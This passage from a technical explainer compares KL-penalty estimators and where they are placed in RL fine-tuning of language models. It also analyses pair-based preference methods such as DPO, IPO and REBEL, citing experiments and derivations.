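When the samples come from the current policy, two simple methods give the right gradient on average. One subtracts beta times the response's log-ratio from its reward, and the other adds beta times half the squared log-ratio to the loss. GRPO's usual penalty instead follows the gradient of a forward KL at each token, though models often train stably with it.

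### Three estimates of one number

Let w now stand for the reference policy's probability of a response divided by the policy's, which is a different ratio from the importance weight. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates of KL(policy || reference) from the policy's own samples:

K1 = −log w

K2 = ½ (log w)²

K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the log-ratio, so its average is the KL divergence by definition. K3 has the same average because w − 1 averages to zero, as long as the policy can produce every response that the reference policy can. K2's average differs from the KL divergence but is close to it when the two policies are similar.

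K1 is noisy because its positive and negative values largely cancel, while K2 and K3 are never negative. Schulman tested all three on two normal distributions whose means differed by a tenth of a standard deviation. The standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for K1 and 1.42 times for K2 and K3. Estimating the KL to within about 10% would therefore take roughly 40,000 samples with K1 and 200 with K3. K2's bias was 0.2%, but it rose to 25% when the means were one standard deviation apart.

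The table shows the estimates in the three-response example when the policy has reached the target for beta = 1. The true KL is 0.323.

| Estimate | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 | 0.323 | 0.765 |
| K2 | 0.528 | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.345 | 0.222 |
| K3 | 0.766 | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.323 | 0.257 |

K3 is usually the best choice for monitoring the KL during training. Training itself needs a gradient, however, and Schulman's note deals only with the accuracy of the value.

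### In the reward or in the loss

As with the sampled entropy bonus, the gradient of an estimate's average has two parts, one from changes in the estimate K itself and one from changes in how often each response appears:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[ K ∇log policy ]

If developers put the KL estimate K in the loss, the software computes only E[∇K]. If they subtract K from the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number and computes only E[K ∇log policy]. Either term on its own can differ from the true KL gradient, even when K's average equals the true KL.

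The gradient of the expected K1 is the average of ∇K1 plus the average of K1 × ∇log policy, both over samples from the policy. Since ∇K1 = ∇log policy, the first term averages to zero. Putting K1 in the loss uses only that term, so it adds noise and imposes no penalty on average. Putting K1 in the reward uses the second term, which contains the whole gradient, so the gradient estimate is unbiased.

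The gradient of K2 is K1 ∇log policy. Using K2 in the loss therefore gives exactly the KL gradient, as Tang and Munos point out, even though K2 is a biased estimate of the KL's value.

For K3, ∇K3 = (1 − w) ∇log policy. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest is

−E[ w ∇log policy ] = −(sum of reference × ∇log policy) = ∇KL(reference || policy)

K3 in the loss therefore follows the gradient of the forward KL. Since the two parts must add up to the reverse-KL gradient, K3 in the reward follows

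∇KL(policy || reference) − ∇KL(reference || policy)

Using K3 only in the reward penalises the reverse KL but rewards the forward KL, which grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response approaches zero. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss gives the right gradient.

The next table gives the average gradient for each logit at the same policy as before. Training moves against the penalty's gradient, so a negative number means that training raises the logit.

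| Placement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss (correct) | −0.242 | −0.102 | 0.344 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.321 | −0.008 | 0.329 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.079 | −0.094 | 0.015 |

A's probability has fallen from 0.5 under the reference to 0.179, so a penalty should push it back up. K1 is negative for A, so subtracting it as a penalty raises A's reward. K3 is positive whenever a probability has moved in either direction, so using it in the reward lowers A's reward and pushes its probability down further. K2 in the reward would have the same flaw.

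This push doesn't weaken as the policy samples A less often, because w grows in proportion. The penalties become occasional but enormous. If training starts from the reference policy with beta equal to 1, the average update eventually drives the probabilities of both A and B towards zero.

### Whole responses and single tokens

For a language model, K2 can mean half the square of the whole response's log-ratio, or the sum of half the squares of its tokens' log-ratios. Differentiating the whole-response version gives

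(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T) × (the sum of the tokens' scores)

where ℓ_t is again token t's log-ratio. This is an unbiased estimate of the full KL gradient. The token version multiplies each token's score only by its own ℓ_t. That is correct for the KL of the next token given the text before it, but it leaves out the later penalties discussed in the previous section.

GRPO computes K3 separately for each token and adds it to the loss. On average, the resulting gradient is that of a forward KL at each position, with the preceding text sampled from the policy. A forward KL over whole responses would sample that text from the reference policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the per-token gradient isn't even a partial gradient of any divergence between distributions over whole responses.

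They also argue that K3's restraining effect is an accident. Schulman obtained K3 by adding w − 1 to K1 to reduce noise, and adding any multiple of w − 1 would have left the average unchanged. In the loss, however, the entire penalty comes from this term, so doubling it would double the penalty and removing it would leave none.

### Where K3 in the loss leads

With K3 in the loss, and treating the response as a single choice, the optimum is the same as with the forward KL penalty discussed earlier:

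policy(y | x) = beta × reference(y | x) / ( λ(x) − r(x, y) )

where λ(x) makes the probabilities add to one. Responses with low rewards lose probability in inverse proportion to λ − r, whereas in the usual target they lose it exponentially. When beta is 1, the difference in the three-response example is small. It becomes very large when beta is 0.1:

| Optimum | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, beta = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
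| K3 in the loss, beta = 1 | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
| Target, beta = 0.1 | 5 × 10^−9 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 |
| K3 in the loss, beta = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.946 |

Tang and Munos confirmed this in simulations with 100 possible responses. With the correct gradient, the policy came closer to the target as they increased the number of samples per update. With K3 in the loss, it stopped some distance from the target and approached the forward-KL optimum instead.

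On language models, the difference between K3 in the loss and the correct token gradient depended on how far the policy was from its reference. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started from the reference policy and trained on mathematics problems. At a beta of 0.001, the two methods achieved about the same reward for any given KL. K1 in the loss did worst by this measure, as expected, because it applies no penalty on average. The paper suggests that the first two methods performed similarly because the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two KL divergences to be nearly equal. In the imitation experiment, where the policy started far from its reference, K3 in the loss made little progress in reducing the reverse KL, while the correct token gradient reduced it steadily.

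### Tests of the four placements

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss, first on a model small enough that the KL gradient can be computed exactly. The model produces sequences of zeros and ones, and the probability that the next digit is a one is σ(a + b × the number of ones so far). They compared the exact gradient for a and b with estimates from 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. K1 in the reward had little bias, and K3 in the reward had the most. K1 in the loss had relatively low variance but a large bias, because its average is zero whatever the true gradient is.

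They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, using fresh samples and betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Placement | Gradient of the reverse KL | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several betas |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
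| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Using K1 in the loss made Llama's training unstable at every beta except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper lists a beta of 0.1 as unstable in one place and stable in another. Where training was stable, the results resembled those of runs with no penalty, as the derivation predicts.

For the two stable placements, the researchers averaged accuracy over 32 answers per question and three seeds. The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college questions in physics, chemistry and biology. After 250 steps with beta at 0.05, K1 in the reward had these average relative advantages over K3 in the loss:

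| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A shorter experiment on Qwen, with beta at 0.1, also tested K1 and K3 each in both the reward and the loss. All three unbiased configurations beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and K3 in both places did best out of domain. The comparison is useful because it tests K3 with and without the part of the gradient that is missing when K3 is only in the loss.

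These results support the unbiased placements, but they don't show that removing the bias caused the whole improvement. The same beta can restrain the policy by different amounts depending on which divergence the penalty follows. Shah and colleagues found that a higher beta lowered accuracy with both stable placements, and that K3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference in forward KL. K3 may therefore have done worse partly because it was the stronger penalty. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of KL and entropy don't explain the difference. Comparing accuracy at equal KL would help. Tang and Munos compared training reward at equal KL and found almost no difference.

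### When the samples are stale

None of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient of the whole-response KL if the responses come from an older policy. K3 also stops estimating either KL on tokens from any source other than the current policy, though its value stays non-negative, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

Shah and colleagues describe a correction by Yifan Zhang and colleagues (2025), which multiplies each token's K1 or K3 by its importance weight and adds the product to the loss. The weight's gradient is the weight times the token's score. Differentiating the product therefore gives

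weight × ( ∇K + K ∇log policy )

Weighting K in the loss includes the part of the gradient that K alone would miss, but only if the software also differentiates the weight. Its gradient still contributes even though the weight equals 1 with fresh samples. This gives the KL gradient for each token on the sampled text, so it omits each token's effect on later penalties.

Many systems don't make even the token-level correction. Shah and colleagues note that GRPO omits the importance weight from its KL term. They tested all four placements without it on the number puzzle mentioned earlier, using samples up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old and a beta of 0.005. Training was stable with K3 in the loss or K1 in the reward, and unstable with the other two placements. A run on MATH with samples up to 10 updates old showed the same pattern, and K1 in the reward again had the higher final accuracy. Every placement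 is biased in this setting, so an unbiased gradient can't explain these results. The two stable placements are the same ones that restrain the policy when samples are fresh, and they still do so with stale samples.

### Diffusion language models

K2 was the best of the three estimates in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025), a study of diffusion language models. These models fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right, and they don't provide the usual next-token probabilities. The study therefore replaced the response's log-probability with a lower bound, estimated by masking tokens at random.

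In one experiment, models were trained on Sudoku with each estimate in the loss. With K1, training made some progress before the reward collapsed to zero, and the KL estimate became strongly negative. With K3, the reward stagnated at a low level and the gradient occasionally spiked to extreme values. With K2, training was smooth and reached the highest reward.

The spikes come from w. If the policy's log-probability for a whole response is 10 higher than the reference policy's, K2 is 50 and K3 is about 9. If it is 10 lower, K2 is still 50, but K3 is about 22,000. Token-level K3 rarely gets that large because the log-probabilities of individual tokens differ by less. The comparison is therefore good evidence against differentiating K3 for whole responses, but not much evidence about GRPO's token-level version. It also omits K1 in the reward. K2's gradient is only approximately right here because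 the log-probabilities are approximate.

### Using the whole vocabulary

K1, K2 and K3 use only the probability of the token the policy sampled. But the models compute probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and using all of them reduces the noise.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) take this approach in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. They warn that K1 has high variance and can be negative, even though the KL divergence never is. Their alternative uses Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average given what is already known. For text, we sample a response but compute the KL at each position by summing over all possible next tokens. This keeps the estimate correct on average and can't increase the variance. Differentiating this estimate still gives only the token-level gradient.

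Storing every probability takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a 1,000-token response requires 150 million numbers for each model. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, propose a top-k estimate that keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position:

1. Add up policy × log-ratio over the k most likely tokens.
2. Draw one extra token from the rest of the vocabulary.
3. Multiply its log-ratio by the total probability of that rest, and add the product to the sum.

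If the top 32 tokens have 99% of the probability, the randomly drawn token has a weight of 0.01. The estimate's value is unbiased for any k, but its gradient needs a correction. Differentiating policy × log-ratio produces an extra term, ∇policy, for each token. These terms add up to zero over the whole vocabulary but not over the top k, so the uncorrected estimate also pushes probability away from the most likely tokens.

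Zhang and Ba also correct the sampled token estimates. They multiply K3 by the token's probability divided by a copy of that probability that the software treats as a constant. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient is the token's score, which supplies the missing part of the gradient. Multiplying a constant copy of K1 by the same factor is an alternative, and both versions have the right value and token-level gradient.

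They tested these ideas by training Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. They also replaced the fixed reference policy with a moving average of the policy's own past parameters. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Penalty | Reference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Fixed | 31.2 |
| K3 in the loss | Moving average | 34.8 |
| Top-k reverse KL | Moving average | 36.4 |
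| Top-k reverse KL, with an extra push away from the top k | Moving average | 42.5 |
| Top-k forward KL | Moving average | 42.3 |

Reducing the noise helped, but the version with the right reverse-KL gradient still did much worse than both the forward KL and the version with the extra push, which acts like an entropy bonus. This doesn't contradict the derivations, because a penalty can help a model learn to search without leading it to the target defined by the original objective. Training with a moving reference policy no longer aims at that fixed target anyway.

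Zhang and Ba also argue that reasoning models should use token-level penalties, even though the whole-response gradient is the correct one for the objective. Noise is a plausible reason. If token log-ratios were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 4,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of 6.3. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty would then have a standard deviation of 0.63, while that of a right-or-wrong reward is at most 0.5. With a beta of 0.005, the penalty's would be only 0.03. Zhang and Ba's main evidence is weaker than this argument, because they compare GRPO with WARP, which uses a whole-response penalty and scored only 10.6%, but also differs from GRPO in other ways. Shah and colleagues changed only the estimate and its placement, and got their best results with K1 in the reward, on responses of at most 1,024 tokens.

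### Does reasoning training need the penalty?

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when a program can check the answer and the samples are fresh. According to Shah and colleagues, the 2025 training recipe DAPO omits it to let the model explore further and to avoid keeping the reference policy in memory. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the run without a penalty did best. But all the runs with a penalty used a beta of 0.1, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a weaker one.

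The main reason to keep the penalty is stability. Zhang and Ba found that a small positive beta was needed to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's parameters, and they note that some large training runs still include the penalty. In the runs with stale samples, a beta of only 0.005 made the difference between stable and unstable training. Even there the penalty may be replaceable, because Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference policy closed the gap between runs with and without the penalty.

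Developers who use a reward model have more reason to be cautious about dropping the KL penalty, because a reward model is easier to exploit than a program that checks a final answer. When Çağatan and Akgün replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, their runs often overoptimised. The success of reasoning models trained without a penalty therefore doesn't show that it is unnecessary in RLHF.

Dropping the penalty also changes which policies are optimal. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If beta and gamma are both zero, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, whether it explains the answer in many ways or repeats one solution word for word. Any positive beta breaks the tie. As beta approaches zero, the target approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which keeps the relative frequencies of the correct solutions. A very small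 beta pulls the policy only weakly towards that distribution, so training may end before the policy gets there.

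## How do losses on pairs of responses avoid the normaliser?

A pair loss trains the policy on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels and nobody has to compute it. For responses a and b, let h be the difference between their log-ratios:

h = log( policy(a | x)/reference(a | x) ) − log( policy(b | x)/reference(b | x) )

Beta × h equals the relative reward r(x, a) − r(x, b) when the policy has reached the target, by the pair identity. Before then, beta × h is the policy's implied relative reward, which training can correct using human choices or a reward model's scores. The drawback is that a pair loss constrains only the relative probabilities of a and b and leaves their combined probability undetermined.

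### Fitting the policy to choices

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by putting beta × h into the Bradley–Terry model in place of a reward difference. If people preferred a to b, the loss is

−log σ( beta h )

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward network, but with the policy in place of the network. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

Each gradient step raises a's log-probability and lowers b's. The size of the step is proportional to 1 − σ(beta h), the probability of the wrong choice under the policy's implied rewards. This weight is 0.5 when training starts from the reference policy, 0.12 when the implied reward gap, beta h, is 2, and 0.88 when the gap is −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate when trained without this weight.

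Each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, ideally both sampled from the reference policy. Developers who reuse public comparisons often don't have the model that generated the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference policy, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that generated the data.

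Minimising the DPO loss exactly gives the target distribution if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons are unlimited and connect all the responses, and the policy can represent any distribution.

Preference maximum likelihood, which the earlier table of summarisation results lists as preference likelihood, assumes instead that choices reveal the ideal model's own probabilities. Its loss is

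−log σ( gamma [ log policy(a | x) − log policy(b | x) ] ) + beta KL(policy || reference)

The first term has the same kind of gradient as DPO's loss but doesn't contain the reference policy. When beta is zero, the loss is DPO's with a uniform reference policy, and under the assumed choice rule its exact minimiser is the ideal model. A positive beta pulls the minimiser towards the reference policy and requires fresh samples, though these need no labels.

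### Fitting the policy to rewards

REBEL uses the size of the relative reward, whereas a recorded choice shows only its sign. In each round, Gao and colleagues sample two responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model and minimise

[ beta h_t − ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]²

Here h_t is the same difference of log-ratios as h, but measured from the policy at the start of round t instead of the original reference policy. The gradient step raises a's log-probability and lowers b's in proportion to the relative reward minus the implied relative reward. If the implied relative reward is larger than the actual one, the step reverses. At the start of a round h_t is zero, so the step is proportional to the relative reward, and b's reward acts as a baseline for a's.

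If the regression is exact for every pair, the new policy is the old one multiplied by exp(r/beta) and renormalised. Gao and colleagues identify this as mirror descent, in which each step maximises the gain minus a divergence from the current point. An exact first round from the reference policy reaches the target, but later rounds go past it. In the three-response example with beta equal to 1, C's probability is 0.53 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.93 after three.

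Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward keeps the original target fixed. If this penalty has coefficient beta and the regression uses a separate coefficient κ, each exact round multiplies the remaining error in h by 1 − beta/κ. The summarisation experiment in *Beyond RLHF* used beta = 0.05 and κ = 1 for its REBEL runs. If its penalty entered through the reward, an exact round would remove 5% of the remaining error, and halving the error would take about 14 rounds.

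A large network can't fit the regression exactly everywhere. But if the parameter change is small enough for log-probabilities to change linearly, the regression becomes an ordinary least-squares problem. Gao and colleagues show that its solution is a step of the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the usual gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's distribution, so multiplying by its inverse lets parameters that barely affect the responses change a lot. For a model with billions of parameters, the matrix has billions of rows and columns and is too large to store. REBEL avoids forming it by running ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss.

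Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't need an exact regression. After T rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected reward within 1/√T + √(Cε) of any comparison policy's, ignoring constants. Here ε is the average squared error on the sampled pairs, and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplied b. The guarantee covers only reward, so it doesn't show that training reaches the target distribution.

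The regression can also use stored pairs. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) compute the rewards once in advance and then train much as in DPO. They prove that the exact minimiser is the target distribution if rewards are finite, the reference policy can produce every response, and the data can include every pair. The proof doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model.

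Preference distillation compares choice probabilities instead of rewards. The reward model predicts that people choose a with probability q = σ( r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b) ), and the policy implies a probability p = σ( gamma [ log policy(a | x) − log policy(b | x) ] ). The loss is the KL divergence from the first prediction to the second:

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

*Beyond RLHF* adds a KL penalty towards the reference policy here too. Without that penalty, the gradient step is proportional to q − p. Increasing the reward gap from 6 to 10 raises q only from 0.998 to 0.99995 but raises REBEL's regression target by 4. Preference distillation is therefore less sensitive than REBEL to the exact size of a large reward gap.

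| Method | Size of the push towards a and away from b | Data | Exact minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − implied probability of the observed choice | Labelled pairs | reference × exp(r/beta), normalised |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 1 − implied probability of the observed choice | Labelled pairs, and fresh responses if beta is positive | exp(r/gamma), normalised, if beta is zero |
| REBEL | Relative reward − implied relative reward | Fresh pairs and a reward | In each round, current policy × exp(r/beta), normalised |
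| Preference distillation | q − p | Stored or fresh pairs and a reward model | exp(r̂/gamma), normalised, if beta is zero |

### What the cancellation costs

Multiplying the probabilities of a and b by the same number leaves h unchanged. Both probabilities can therefore fall without raising the loss, as long as other responses gain the lost probability.

Suppose the data in the three-response example compare only A and B, and people choose B 73% of the time. With beta equal to 1, DPO's average loss is 0.582, its lowest possible value, for every policy in this table.

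| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C keeps its reference probability | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 |
| Target | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Nearly all probability on C | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.990 |

In the last row, B's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.006, although people usually prefer it to A. The data contain no information about C, so C could be gibberish.

Real preference data usually have only one label for each pair, which makes the problem worse. Fisch and colleagues study the case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every recorded preference is then unanimous, so DPO's loss always falls as the implied reward gap grows. The loss approaches its minimum of zero as the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero, provided that the preferred ones fall more slowly or not at all. Some of the policies that minimise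 it put almost all their probability on responses outside the data. The choice of beta can slow this process but doesn't change which policies minimise the loss.

A network shares parameters between responses, which can cause the same failure in a different way. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple model that draws every word independently from one distribution. Suppose people prefer "the film is good" to "the film is bad", and the vocabulary is those five words. The model gives each word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. DPO raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount, s, and leaves the other scores unchanged.

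| s | h | Probability of "the film is good" | Probability of "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 × 10^−7 | 0.92 |

The preferred sentence becomes slightly more likely at first, then extremely unlikely because "good" takes probability away from the words that both sentences share. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability keeps falling in this model. They also find that the decline is faster when the two responses are similar. A real language model can condition each word on the words before it, so it can avoid this failure. But Fisch and colleagues cite several studies in which the probability of preferred responses fell during DPO training.

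*Beyond RLHF* proves that the error of preference maximum likelihood and preference distillation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, even with beta at zero. This is consistent with the degenerate solutions because, like the convergence theorem described earlier, these results assume bounded log-probabilities, which excludes policies that give rejected responses almost no probability. In practice, something else has to exclude those policies, such as a penalty or early stopping.

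### Limiting the implied gap

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace DPO's overfitting to its use of unlimited rewards. If people always choose *a* over *b*, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the target distribution gives *b* zero probability whatever the value of beta. Small samples often look unanimous even when preferences are not. If people choose *a* over *b* 80% of the time, three independent comparisons all favour *a* about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite.

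Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from the data distribution. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force even when choices are unanimous. The loss for a preferred response a and a rejected response b is

( h − 1/(2 beta) )²

The gradient step raises h when it is below 1/(2 beta) and lowers it when it is above. With beta at 0.1, the target for a pair with a unanimous preference is h = 5, which multiplies the odds of a over b by about 148. If 80% of the labels favour a, the best h for that pair, considered alone, is 3.

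Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single minimiser if the data distribution, the reference policy and the policy being trained can all produce exactly the same responses. The minimiser is IPO's target, which differs from the usual one. If the reference policy supplies the data and beta is 1, IPO's target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256. This is much closer to the reference policy than the usual target of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, because the win probabilities differ by less than the rewards.

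IPO sets the same target value for h on every pair that has a single label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this strengthens the training signal for pairs that are nearly tied and weakens it for pairs with a clear winner. IPO also doesn't determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data, because its loss still depends only on h.

The regression used by Fisch and colleagues also keeps the gaps finite, since a reward model's scores are finite. To keep probability from moving to other responses, they add a forward KL penalty, KL(reference || policy), which grows when the policy gives low probability to responses that the reference policy produces. Estimating this penalty requires only stored samples.

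The experiments used 30,000 summary comparisons and varied the share won by the longer summary from 20% to 80%. A reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results. The distilled policies, particularly those with the extra penalty, did better than DPO and IPO when the data had a length bias. Without the bias, the methods performed similarly.

### Why coverage matters more for stored pairs

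Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that losses like DPO's can converge to the optimal policy from stored data if and only if the data cover the whole range of possible responses. RL on fresh samples needs only partial coverage, roughly of the responses that policies close to the reference are likely to produce. DPO's loss depends only on the stored pairs, but the KL penalty in RL acts on whatever the policy currently produces, so it can discourage the policy from producing responses that the data don't cover.

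Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, which combines DPO's loss on stored pairs with a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. *Beyond RLHF* used the same kind of penalty for preference maximum likelihood in its summarisation experiment, and the resulting policies diverged from the reference policy about half as much as DPO's did.

But the penalty can't replace the missing comparisons. In the example where the data compare only A and B, adding a very small KL penalty to DPO's loss gives C a probability of 0.22, close to its reference probability of 0.2. This rules out the policy that almost always answers C, but the target's probability for C is 0.53. Reaching the target requires information about C's reward. REBEL gets this information from the reward model whenever it samples C, so its result depends on how accurately the reward model scores C, which people may never have compared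 with another response.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) weakens the coverage requirement without fresh samples or a reward model. The method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them using a worst-case rule that favours responses on which the policies agree. When the policy is a table with a separate entry for each response, the method's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover one comparison policy, whereas DPO's depends on coverage of all the candidate policies. The result doesn't automatically carry over to large networks, though the paper reports good practical performance.

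### What the experiments found

In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran experiments that help separate the effect of fresh samples from that of the loss. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Iterative DPO applies DPO's loss to fresh pairs and uses a reward model to choose the winner in each pair. The table shows win rates as percentages. Each is an average over three seeds, except the 6.9B PPO figure, which comes from another paper.

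| Method | Pairs or samples | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh | 47.2 | 63.1 | not reported |
| PPO | Fresh | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | Fresh | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

Switching DPO to fresh pairs raised the win rate by 4.5 points on the smallest model and 9.4 on the middle one. Replacing its loss with REBEL's added another 7.9 and 7.1 points. Since iterative DPO and REBEL used the same reward model, the second improvement suggests that the size of the reward gap matters, not only its sign. The first improvement is harder to interpret because DPO on stored pairs learned from human labels and used a different set of prompts. REBEL's advantage over PPO was smaller, and on the 6.9B model it was well within the noise.

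Gao and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on pairs made from the best and worst of five responses. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias towards long answers, was 22.9% before training, 44.9% after DPO and 48.3% after one round of REBEL on the same pairs. A second round raised it to 50.0%, but the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell from 34.5 to 30.4, which Gao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

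*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) adapts REBEL to cases where users' preferences differ from those in the training data. Its updates minimise the worst-case loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution. Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier robust and standard methods on three sets of tasks, including preference mixtures that the model hadn't seen in training.

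*Beyond RLHF* compared preference maximum likelihood with DPO, and preference distillation with REBEL, on the same Llama model. Training used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10 for answers to 80 open-ended questions, and the other columns are percentages.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena Hard |
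|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.10 | 29.62 | 28.71 | 26.8 |
| DPO | 8.32 | 44.72 | 43.94 | 45.1 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 8.30 | 53.23 | 50.43 | 46.5 |
| REBEL | 8.17 | 52.04 | 44.99 | 39.8 |
| Preference distillation | 8.18 | 54.49 | 46.86 | 41.9 |

Preference maximum likelihood beat DPO by 8.5 points on the length-controlled measure, and preference distillation beat REBEL by 2.5. Both pairs nearly tied on MT-Bench. The paper gives no error bars for this experiment, so the smaller differences could be noise. The scores also aren't comparable with those in Gao and colleagues' paper, where the same untrained model had a length-controlled rate 6.7 points lower.

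The settings make it hard to attribute these gains to the theory. *Beyond RLHF* presents the KL penalty as protecting preference maximum likelihood from DPO's degenerate solutions, but the penalty's coefficient was zero in this run. That left DPO without the reference policy, and with a gamma of 0.005 where DPO had a beta of 0.05. Either change could explain the improvement.

The REBEL run didn't test REBEL's exact solution either. Following Gao and colleagues' configuration, it used a beta of 10^−6, at which a reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 100,000, far more than one pass over the data can produce. The implied gap therefore stayed negligible, and training in effect pushed the responses in each pair apart in proportion to their relative reward.

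Online methods, which train on fresh samples, have done better overall. Fisch and colleagues cite six studies that found this advantage, especially where the reference policy rarely produces high-reward responses. This agrees with the coverage results, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The wide gap between DPO and RLHF in the summarisation experiment of *Beyond RLHF* may partly reflect the longer training described earlier. In the same paper's UltraFeedback experiment, both methods that learn directly from choices beat both reward-based methods on Arena Hard.

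DPO, which trains on stored pairs, still used less time and memory per batch than REBEL in measurements by Gao and colleagues. REBEL used less than PPO because it doesn't train a value network. DPO is therefore a reasonable choice when the reference policy already produces good responses fairly often and the stored pairs include them. If good responses are rare, REBEL or another method that samples fresh responses is more likely to find them.

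## What happens when the normaliser is estimated from a few samples?

A policy can learn from one response at a time if log Z(x) is known, because the target's log-ratio for that response is r(x, y)/beta − log Z(x). Developers can estimate log Z(x) from a small group of responses to the same prompt, but the estimate is unreliable when good responses are rare. Replacing this estimate with the mean reward makes training more stable, but in effect adds a second penalty on departures from the starting policy. Other methods turn the group's rewards into relative weights, so the estimated normaliser cancels.

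### Regression on single responses

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model Kimi K1.5 in rounds of regression. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, derive the method from the loss

[ r(x, y) − beta log Z(x) − beta log( policy(y | x)/start(y | x) ) ]²

where start is the policy at the beginning of the round. It supplies the samples and takes the place of the reference policy, so Z(x) is the average of exp(r/beta) over its responses. As with REBEL, several exact rounds would go past the target that the original reference policy defines.

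When the policy reaches the round's target, the loss is zero for every response, whichever model wrote it. Training can therefore reuse samples after the policy has changed, without importance weights. But the regression needs log Z(x). With k sampled rewards, the natural estimate is

log Z(x) ≈ log( [ exp(r_1/beta) + … + exp(r_k/beta) ]/k )

The quantity inside the logarithm equals Z(x) on average, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the estimate of log Z(x) is too low on average.

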